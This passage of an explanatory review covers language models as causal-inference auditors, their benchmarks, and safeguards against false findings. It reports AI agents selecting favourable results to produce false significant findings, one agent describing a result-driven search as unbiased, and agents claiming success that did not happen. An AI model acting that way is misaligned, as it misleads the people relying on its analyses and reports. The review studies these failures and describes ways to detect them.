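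But the question is about the average over all farms. In this example, farms on impermeable subsoil never irrigate, whatever the subsidy, so the data contain no information about what irrigation would do there.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in all three runs, while seven models gave the same wrong answer in all three, though for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 worked out that an instrument gives only the effect on farms that respond to it, then guessed that the question came from a course with a less careful answer key. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this limit too, but assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which the story doesn't state. Qwen 3.6 35B confirmed only that the subsidy was a valid instrument.

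The most common kind of wrong answer in the test was treating an unidentifiable effect as identifiable. The twelve models did this 796 times over both exams, and 502 of those cases were in scenes built around an instrument.

The same mistake is easy to make in an audit. Suppose a developer adds a line to randomly chosen prompts suggesting that the agent search the web. If the line affects failure only by changing whether the agent searches, it works as an instrument. The developer can then estimate the effect of searching in runs where the line changed whether the agent searched. The effect may be different in runs where the agent would have searched, or not searched, with or without the line.

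Claude Opus 4.8's answer would arguably be reasonable if it clearly stated the linearity assumption. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives no credit for some defensible approaches, such as reporting a range of possible effects, so the abstention score partly measures whether a model adopts their standard. For an audit, the strict standard still seems the better default, because an auditor can always add "if the effect is the same in every run, it is 2 points" and let the reader judge whether the condition is plausible.

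### Abstaining too often

The opposite error, abstaining when the data do determine the effect, occurred 261 times. It was most common where an unrecorded common cause made the problem look hopeless but the *front-door* method would have solved it. This method works when the treatment acts on the outcome entirely through a recorded intermediate variable that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect. With x for the treatment, m for the intermediate variable and y for the outcome, the formula is:

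P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The first factor is how the treatment changes the intermediate variable, m. The inner sum is how m changes the outcome, averaged over the usual mix of treatments so that the hidden cause can't distort it. In a log, m might be the amount of text that a search adds to the agent's working memory. The method would fail if harder tasks also produced longer search results, so an auditor using it needs to defend the assumption that they don't.

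GPT-5.5 was especially prone to needless abstention. On the hard exam, it abstained wrongly more often than it failed to abstain when it should have. An overall abstention score doesn't separate these two errors. The difference matters to anyone commissioning an audit, because a model that abstains too rarely will report effects that the log can't support, while one that abstains too often will dismiss effects that it can.

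Whether a model abstains also changes from run to run. On the 22 hard-exam questions about average effects that called for abstention, the open-weight model K2-MoVA abstained in at least one of three runs on 95% of the questions, but in all three on only 64%. Asking the auditor the same question several times is an easy way to find these inconsistencies.

Leban and colleagues read the records of eight leading models and found that 61% of the errors on right-or-wrong questions traced back to the model's first statement of a causal plan. It therefore makes sense to ask the auditor to explain why the effect is identifiable before it estimates anything. A reviewer can check a paragraph of argument much faster than a finished analysis.

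### How far off the numbers are

When an effect is identifiable, the leading models usually choose a suitable method. Noisy measurements are what hurt the estimates. Claude Fable 5.1's median error on the hard exam was 0.032 under the mildest noise and 0.212 under the worst. (The test divides the size of the error by one plus the size of the true effect.)

The models' uncertainty estimates were much worse. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but only 39% of the 2,231 effect intervals contained it. Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% under the worst noise. Even GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time.

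Leban and colleagues attribute most of the misses to overconfidence about a roughly correct estimate. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was near the true value by their measure, but the interval was too narrow. It would typically have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value.

That reading is too generous for small effects. An estimate counts as near if the error, after the division above, is at most 0.25. An auditor that found no effect of the search tool would still count as near, because missing a 7.5-point reduction gives an error of only 0.07. Something similar happened in a front-door scene where the true effect was -0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated -0.017, with an interval from -0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The other leading models gave nearly the same estimate in every run, because noise in the intermediate variable had hidden most of its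 relationship to the treatment.

Agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Repeating the analysis exposes unstable judgements, but it can't reveal an error that every model makes for the same reason. Checking the measurements against a sample of true values is more likely to reveal that kind of error.

The ranking on the hard exam depends on how much weight these interval errors get. GLM 5.3 came first overall, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Astra came fourth because of its interval errors. Summarising the interval scores by their median, which is not affected by the worst misses, puts Claude Fable 5.1 first and GLM 5.3 fourth.

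### Why other tests give different pictures

Each story in CausalDS describes which variables affect which, and on the realistic exam the models recovered the whole causal graph in 606 of 612 attempts. In a real audit, the auditor usually has to find this information itself, because it is scattered across documentation, code and the people who built the system.

Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this missing part in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*. They gave six models the names of eight medical variables, with descriptions of varying detail but no data, and asked which variables directly cause which. Most models listed too many links. Several weaker ones drew a direct link from smoking to breathlessness, even when they were told that the effect runs through lung disease. An auditor that makes this kind of mistake may adjust for the wrong variables, such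 as a run length that the search tool itself changed.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It scored nearly perfectly and more often expressed uncertainty in ambiguous cases. But the eight variables come from the "Asia" network, a standard teaching example that the model may well have seen in training. Scores also depended heavily on how much help the descriptions gave. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 out of 1 with names alone and 0.84 when the descriptions included explicit causal hints.

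GPT-4.1 scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on this test, depending on the descriptions, but only 37% on CausalPitfalls, even with code. Because the same model took both tests, the gap can't come from a difference between models. Naming plausible links among familiar medical variables is a different task from analysing a dataset, and a rubric that rewards explanation also changes how answers are scored.

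Performance also depends on the model's generation. On the realistic CausalDS exam, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% of the binary tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 96.1%. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest pass rate but ranked eleventh of twelve overall because its estimates and intervals were sometimes very far off.

Two other tests use data from published research. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has agents choose a causal method and carry it out in Python, on tasks from papers, textbooks and simulated data. According to Leban and colleagues, it scores the choice of method and the error in the estimated effect, but not the stated uncertainty. A model could therefore do well on it with uncertainty intervals that CausalDS would score as badly wrong.

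*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the research design separately from the estimate. The general strategy was right in 84% of cases, but the full specification was right in only 30%. If the strategy is to use an instrument, for example, the specification must also name the instrument and the variables to adjust for. Since the reference answers come from existing analyses, some of the other 70% may be defensible choices that the original researchers didn't make. Even so, a reviewer who sees the right method named in an audit report should check which columns and runs went into it.

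## Keeping repeated analysis from producing false findings

If an auditor runs many analyses and decides which one to report after seeing the results, it can report an effect that doesn't exist, even if it chose a sound method and applied it to the right columns.

Suppose a developer switches on a memory module in randomly chosen runs of an agent, and the module has no effect. The auditor compares failures, timeouts, cost, run length and user ratings separately for four kinds of task, which makes twenty reasonable comparisons. For each, it computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the module had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so each comparison has a 5% chance of being a false positive. If the twenty comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant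 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The report may then state that the module causes timeouts on coding tasks (p = 0.03). Anyone who reruns the code will get the same number, and no step contains an error, but the report leaves out the other nineteen comparisons. Researchers call this p-hacking, and it can happen without bad intent or many tests. An auditor that looks at a chart and then tests the most striking difference has run only one test, but it chose that test because of what the data showed.

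### Eleven models and a treatment with no effect

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated analysis produces false findings. The researchers took records from real databases, such as motor-racing results and beer reviews, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment to them. Because the treatment had no effect, any statistically significant effect was a false finding. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments.

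Each model had ten rounds per experiment. In each round, it wrote a program that adjusted for something recorded before the treatment, such as how many ratings a user had already given. Any such adjustment is legitimate in a randomised experiment, and a good one makes the estimate more precise. The model then saw the resulting estimate and p-value and revised its program. At the end, it told a product team whether the effect was significant.

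When the models searched on the full data, they reported a false effect in an average of 11.1% of experiments, with a range of 9.6% to 12.5% across models. The average was 6.8%, with a range of 5.4% to 7.9%, when they had to choose the program for each batch of data before seeing that batch's results. The first program each model wrote, before it had seen any results, had a false-effect rate of 7.5%, so searching on the full data added about 3.6 percentage points.

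Ten independent tests would have produced a false positive 40% of the time. The increase here was much smaller, probably because the models could change only the adjustment. Unlike the auditor of the memory module, they couldn't switch to another outcome or subgroup.

### Why fixing the analysis first protects it

The Lock Before Reveal procedure, from He et al., divides the experiment into batches. Before revealing each batch, the system locks the adjustment program and the predictions based on it, using only earlier data. It then reveals the batch, scores it once and never revises that score. The agent may use the batch to improve its analysis of later batches, and the final estimate averages all the scores.

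The protection comes from the coin flip that assigns the treatment. Let A be 1 for a treated case and 0 otherwise, let Y be its outcome, and let m₁ and m₀ be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. If half the cases get the treatment, the score for one case is:

score = m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes the case would have with and without treatment. Averaged over the coin flip, the third term equals Y₁ − m₁ and the last equals Y₀ − m₀. The predictions m₁ and m₀ cancel, leaving the true effect, Y₁ − Y₀. This works however bad the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on how the coin landed. An agent that picks its program after seeing the batch breaks that condition, because it can favour predictions whose errors happen to correlate with the treatment.

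To check this, He and colleagues took the programs that models had written under the locked procedure, ran them on the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The programs were the same, so the increase came from choosing among them afterwards.

Locking loses little precision because every batch still counts as evidence. The agents' intervals were 13% to 17% narrower than unadjusted intervals. Setting aside part of the data for the search, the more familiar precaution, made them 2% to 7% wider.

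The guarantee applies only to randomised experiments with known assignment probabilities. In an ordinary log, fixing the analysis first would still stop an auditor from picking a favourable result, but it wouldn't remove confounding. Someone also has to withhold the data until then, because an auditor that can already see the whole log can't fix its analysis in advance.

### When the prompt asks for a particular answer

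Audit requests often hint at the expected answer, as in "find out how the search tool is hurting us". Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of hint in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked the coding agents Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and gave them survey data that 73 human research teams had already analysed.

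Each agent ran the whole analysis twenty times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support, and one told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

The stated belief had no detectable effect. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, and the verdicts changed no more than chance would explain. The instruction to select supportive results had a very different effect on Claude Code:

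| Agent | Prompt | Estimates significantly in favour | Runs concluding in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supportive results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supportive results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its written verdict reversed. Someone checking only the regressions would have noticed almost nothing.

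Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the selective prompt, only 8 did. Of the 20 runs under that prompt, 18 concluded in favour, so these must include at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule, but also at least 6 of the 8 with one. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. A decision rule therefore gives little protection unless a reviewer checks that the conclusion follows it.

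The study covers one question and two agents, and only one agent clearly shows the reversal. Claude Code was also following instructions in the prompt, which gives readers of an audit report a reason to ask for the prompt as well as the code.

### Whether agents p-hack without being told to

According to He and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' safeguards against seeking significance fail when someone simply rephrases the request. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite the same paper for a stronger claim, that autonomous research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. The first description is more favourable to the models because it implies that the safeguards still work in other cases.

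Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that estimates hardly move under pressure seems to conflict with either description, but it covers all the estimates an agent produced. An agent can run the same fifty regressions under any prompt and then base its conclusion on the favourable few without changing the overall distribution. Detecting selection requires looking at the result the agent chooses to report.

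In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. The agents could choose among nine outcomes measured at two times, as well as subgroups and regression specifications, so they had far more analyses to choose from than the models in the Lock Before Reveal experiment.

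The prompt also encouraged the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was, but 31% to 85% of the reports with significant findings, depending on the agent, included no concrete reason for doubt in their opening.

A model that resists one kind of pressure can still give in to another. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents took on pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Yet GPT-6-Luna produced false findings on 98% of the simulated datasets.

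### Replaying the agent on resampled data

One could ask the auditor to correct for the number of tests it ran. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by that number. GPT-6.1-Sol did something equivalent when Gunsilius and colleagues gave it data from a well-known study of minimum wages and restaurant jobs. It counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

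That count isn't reliable, because it depends on what the agent happens to find in the data. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in the same data, Sol's count ranged from 12 to 1,252. In the simulated trial, no agent gave a corrected p-value as its headline figure.

Their alternative uses something that human analysts can't offer, which is that one can reset an agent and run it again:

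1. Let the agent finish, and keep its analysis code and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating any case within a subsample.
3. Run the saved code on each subsample. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most p, and the rest.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on subsamples from both groups.
5. Count how often it chooses the same analysis. Call the share a₁ among favourable subsamples and a₀ among the rest.

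If a₁ is larger than a₀, the agent is choosing this analysis partly because of its results. The corrected p-value is:

corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

If there were no real effect, a share p of datasets would still look at least this favourable by chance. The formula gives this share among only the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, the p-value does not change.

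In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase had raised employment, with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.0433. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected p-value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding no longer passes the test.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting results on these data. It declined to lead with the most striking result, because picking the smallest p-value from about thirty attempts would overstate the evidence. The same model reported false findings on 74% of the simulated datasets, so the check for selection has to be repeated for each audit.

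An agent's own account of its search is a poor substitute for replaying the search. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but in its log it described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Replays showed that it chose this analysis about two and a half times as often on favourable subsamples as on the others. The finding still survived, though its p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030.

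In the simulated trial, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98.0% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies with a placebo treatment, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. The replay test also misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, and the test chosen in advance detected one in 78.8%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

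### What replay assumes

The prompt has to be independent of the data. If a developer reads a draft and tells the auditor to look again at timeouts, the replays can't reproduce the developer's part in the selection. The auditor must also behave much the same on a subsample as on the full data, which is hard to guarantee when the subsample is a tenth of the size.

The cases must be independent of each other. Repeated runs of an agent on the same task are not independent, so when sampling from an agent log, one should draw whole tasks and keep all the runs of each task together. The method doesn't cover data in which cases depend on each other over time.

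Gunsilius and colleagues also make an assumption they call "trust your agent", which is that the code does what the agent says it does and the agent correctly judges whether two analyses match. If the auditor is a weak model, they suggest having a stronger one check the matches.

Replay also takes a lot of computation. The simulated trial used 640 replays for each finding, and in 19 of 99 cases it produced no estimate because no replay chose the original analysis. Open-ended requests make this failure more likely, so "Does the memory module change the failure rate?" is a better question to give an auditor than "What is interesting in this log?"

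The method corrects a p-value that would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance. If task difficulty confounds the comparison, the corrected p-value is as misleading as the original.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Auditors also use language models to label data, for example to decide from a transcript whether a tool caused a run to fail. This gives them another way to p-hack, because they can reword the labelling prompt until the labels show the expected pattern. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, doesn't prevent this. The model is already available, so anyone can try out prompts before registering one.

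Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that nobody can try yet:

1. Develop the labelling procedure on current models.
2. Register the exact prompt, settings, data, statistical test and rules for invalid answers. Also register which future models are eligible, precisely enough that an outsider could decide whether a new release qualifies.
3. Wait for the first eligible model, run the procedure on it and report the result.

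Researchers tested this with 20 models and 11 versions of the prompt and settings, on two tasks where they knew the correct answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The researchers assumed that humans had written all of them. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time.

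A version counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. A hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

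With 100 diary pairs, 53% is only three answers above an even split, and rejecting chance in a statistical test would take 59%. About a quarter of all valid combinations of model and prompt passed the 53% threshold, which is close to the share of hacks that survived (27%). So the protocol seems to remove most of the advantage of searching for a good prompt, but it doesn't remove any bias in the next model.

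Simply waiting for a newer model wouldn't give the same protection, because a researcher could search for a new hack once that model came out. At least one version of the hack worked on four of the six models released after the registration. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days in the period studied. The protocol detected real effects about as well as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

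Someone could still register many versions privately and publish the one that succeeds, although registries have some defences against this. A more important limit for audits is that only the model is new, so if an auditor has already searched a log and found a chance pattern in the recorded timeouts, a new model will find the same pattern. Preregistration for a future model protects the labelling step, but the auditor's choice of comparison still needs fresh runs, locking or replay.

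### Choosing a valid test in the first place

All these remedies depend on the auditor's test being valid on its own. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to use sound methods from letting only the evidence shape the conclusion, and treats both as necessary for reliable analysis.

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks drawn from economics and biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. The agent gets a question, a dataset and a description of the data, and must choose a test, run it, and report a p-value and a conclusion.

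GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 92.9% of the time on the 203 easier tasks and 58.3% of the time on the 222 hard ones, which need careful modelling or contain problems such as outliers. Only 30.5% of its attempts at the hard tasks gave both the right conclusion and a p-value close to the reference. Some of the other p-values may come from defensible alternative methods, but the wrong conclusions are harder to justify. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

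One task was to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values, but used ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a significant association. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant association. Miao and colleagues also trained a small model for this kind of work, and it reached the right conclusion on 65.8% of the hard tasks.

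Repeated runs of the same task can also produce false findings in agent logs. Suppose 1,000 runs consist of twenty attempts at each of fifty tasks, and each task has the search tool either in all its attempts or in none. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be if the runs were independent. The correct interval is then about 3.2 times as wide as one calculated for independent runs. An auditor that treats the runs as independent could report a highly significant effect that the data don't support, even from a single analysis chosen in advance.

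## Letting a model choose the experiments

An auditor that can change and rerun the target system can assign the search tool to runs itself, so it doesn't have to work out from a log why some runs had the tool and others didn't. It can still reach the wrong answer if it chooses the wrong experiments.

Suppose an agent fails in 30% of its runs and the auditor can change two dozen settings. If the auditor removes the search tool and shortens the instructions in the same experiment, and failures fall to 20%, it can't tell which change helped. Changing one thing at a time avoids this problem, but it can miss a cause when another cause produces the same failures. Say the search tool and a file reader can each flood the agent with text, so that removing either one leaves failures at 30% but removing both cuts them to 12%. An auditor that tests only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that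 both tools are harmless.

The auditor can also pick the right setting but change it in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. It may run too few cases to see the effect. With 400 runs of each version, a drop in failures from 30% to 22.5% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 50 runs of each, the margin is 17 points, so the auditor could easily miss a real improvement. After a dozen experiments, it also has to remember what the early ones found.

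### Fifteen experiments to find a fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills on simulated production systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. In each system, a hidden cause has reduced output, and the agent being tested must find the cause and recommend a fix. The agent can set about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. It gets 15 experiments. In each one, it either measures 400 units as they currently run or sets any combination of controls on 400 fresh units. It can run Python on the results.

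In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate makes a nutrient unavailable to the plants, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Correcting it raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because both vary with a hidden difference between planting cohorts. The researchers gave each control its causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much.

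The worlds have nine causal structures, and each defeats a different fix that an agent might choose from correlations alone. Three of them have close equivalents in software audits:

- In a *confounded reversal*, the control that matters correlates with output in the wrong direction. The recorded data suggest lowering a setting that the agent should raise.
- In a *surrogate trap*, one control improves the reported output but not the true output. A change to a software agent could similarly make it report more successes without completing more tasks.
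- In a *dose window*, output rises and then falls as a setting increases, so the agent has to test values on both sides of the best one.

### Separate marks for the fix and the explanation

The evaluator grades a recommended fix by simulating it on the hidden model. Let U(a) be the expected true output under fix a, U(∅) the output if nobody changes anything, and U(a*) the output under the best fix that a search over combinations of up to three controls can find. The share of the possible benefit that the fix recovers is:

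B(a) = (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))

Harmful fixes count as 0, and a fix passes if B(a) is at least 0.9. If the best possible yield in the greenhouse is 1,040 grams, a gain of 350 grams, the agent has to recover 90% of that gain to pass, which means reaching about 1,005 grams.

The agent's causal account is scored separately. The agent must name a signal that tracks the hidden cause and list the decoys, which are signals that correlate with output only through a common cause. It must also say whether each lever (a control that acts on the cause) raises or lowers the true output. Its score is the average over these items, and it needs 0.8 to pass. The decoy score is the number of decoys it correctly named divided by the number of signals that appear on its list, the true list, or both.

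For example, in a world with one lever and two decoys, an agent that misses one decoy and gets everything else right scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and passes. An agent that names the wrong signal for the hidden cause scores at most 0.67, so it fails.

A world counts as accepted if the fix and the account both pass. Chen and colleagues compared models on 54 worlds. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra had 43% of these worlds accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol had 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%.

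A companion suite gives the agent the causal question, so the agent only has to collect and interpret the evidence. On its yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in at least one agent set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% and was also among the best models on the suite's harder tasks. So a model can be very good at answering a causal question and still almost never repair a system when it has to work out what to ask. An auditor asked a specific question, such as whether the search tool raises the failure rate, has an easier job than one asked why the agent fails.

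### Where investigations stop

The hidden model can simulate any combination of controls, so the researchers could grade every combination an agent tried as if it had been the final answer. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which an agent reached each point, using each model's first run.

| Model | Tested a true lever alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
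|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but they tried a working fix in only about half of the worlds. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at the start because it never tested a control that mattered by itself, or tested it only in the unhelpful direction.

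Agents that ran a working fix recommended it in 95% of episodes, so they rarely failed to recognise success. But only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal explanation, and this drop was largest for the Claude models. If an auditor shows that its repair works, a reviewer therefore has good evidence for the repair but still needs separate evidence for the explanation.

No model did well when a system had two things wrong with it. In *competing causes* worlds, two independent causes each account for part of the loss. In *hidden subtype* worlds, a treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is also a second cause to fix. The best fix rate on either structure was 6%, from GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded once in 18 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 worlds of each kind and fixed one competing-causes world and no hidden-subtype worlds. In three hidden-subtype worlds,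 it wrote exactly the right rule for the subgroups but left out the other fix.

These models can sometimes test controls in combination. GPT-6 Astra fixed 61% of the worlds where two controls act mainly together, although Claude Opus 5.5 fixed only 3%. Two separate causes are harder, plausibly because fixing one already improves the output, so the search can seem finished. If an audit reports that a change cut failures from 30% to 20%, it is worth asking what causes the remaining 20%.

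### Memory and the number of experiments

Under the standard rules, the agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, although it can reanalyse stored data with code. When agents got their full history instead, acceptance rose from 41% to 56% for GPT-6 Astra and from 4% to 19% for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 52% of worlds, up from 39%, but its acceptance barely changed, so the full history helped it repair systems but not explain them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change.

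Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate also rose with more experiments, from 17% with 15 to 30% with 30. These comparisons use one run on 54 worlds, and results vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same worlds on three attempts, so a single audit by such a model is a poor guide to what its next audit would find.

### A script that ranks correlations

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a short script that has no language model in it:

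1. Measure the system once as it runs.
2. Rank the controls by how strongly they correlate with output.
3. Test the top three in both directions.
4. Search for the best dose of the one or two that helped most.

The script fixed 51% of the comparison worlds, while GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, averaged 53%. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8%, and trying random controls and doses fixed 8.3%. A more sophisticated procedure, which first inferred a causal graph and then tested the controls next to the output, fixed 40% to 45%, depending on the version.

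Correlations do well on this test, even though it was designed to make them misleading, because the script uses them only to choose which experiments to run. It bases its recommendations on the results of those experiments. A correlation with the wrong sign does little harm if the experiments cover both directions.

The comparison also shows that a fix rate of about 50% is weak evidence of causal understanding, because the script reached it without any. The script described the mechanism poorly and fixed no world with competing causes or hidden subtypes. On the other seven structures, its fix rate was about 68%.

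The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. When GPT-6 Astra also had its full history, it fixed 65% of the worlds. An auditor that can run code could have both advantages by using a script for the first sweep and saving its remaining experiments for combinations and second causes.

### When only the survivors report back

In CausalGame, the test described in the first section, the agent sees damage only on drones that return, so its experiments give it a selected sample of results. The agent can launch 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits one design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. In the antenna scenarios, the best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms break it.

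Chen and colleagues, who are not the ACED researchers, tested 30 models across 14 scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Removing the selection raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents that experimented over many turns, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that submitted a design in a single turn. Experimenting evidently didn't protect the agents from selection. The researchers suspect that biased early results led agents to choose biased experiments later, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

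In 9.7% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a stronger one. This seems to conflict with ACED, where agents nearly always recommended a working fix once they had run it. Batch size may explain much of the difference. If an agent splits 200 drones evenly over ten launches, an observed survival rate of 70% in one 20-drone launch has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the agent may not be able to tell that a design is good. The CausalGame models are also older. The newest, including GPT-5.5, are from the first half of 2026.

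Survival was a poor measure of understanding, since only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Agents' claims of success were also unreliable. In 39 sessions, the agent said it had succeeded with a design that fell clearly below the target. GLM-4.7 claimed success before seeing the result, which was 50.1% survival against a target of 75%. A reviewer should therefore look for the measurement behind any claim that a fix worked.

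### What synthetic worlds leave out

Simulated worlds let researchers grade every experiment, but they differ from real systems in ways that could raise or lower scores. ACED assigns roles at random, so the agent lacks knowledge that a real auditor would have, for example from reading the target system's code. The simulations are easier in other ways, because every experiment starts with fresh units, each control works exactly as set, and nothing drifts over time. In a real agent, a cached search result could carry over from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues note that ACED omits changes over time and measurement error, among other things, and they warn against treating success on it as evidence that a model is ready for real use.

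Operators of cloud software face a more realistic version of the problem when a fault in one service spreads to others and they have to trace the symptoms back to their source. Engineers call this root-cause analysis. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests models on this task with 335 failures from three enterprise systems and 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and request histories. The model can choose which data to look at but can't change anything. In January 2025, the best agent diagnosed 11.34% of the failures correctly.

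In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran OpenRCA's agent on all 335 failures with five models. Depending on the model, between 3.9% and 12.5% of the diagnoses correctly identified the faulty component, the time and the reason. The researchers used Claude Code to look for errors in the 1,675 runs and checked its classifications themselves. The agent misread data in 71.2% of runs, failed to examine relevant components or measurements in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. Adding warnings about these errors to the prompt didn't help much. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still misread the data.

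Kim and colleagues conclude that the main errors come from the agent's design, because all five models made them often. But all five used the same design, so we can't tell from the error rates alone what would have happened with another one. The models might share a weakness, or the cases might be hard.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later made the missing comparison in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, testing different agent programs with the same model on 90 cases from eight collections. With GPT-6 Luna, OpenRCA's agent named a faulty component first in 32% of cases, while Codex, a general coding agent that chooses its own queries, did so in 69%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 63% and 86%. The agent's design therefore matters a great deal, as Kim and colleagues thought, but so does the model, since switching models nearly doubled the score of OpenRCA's agent.

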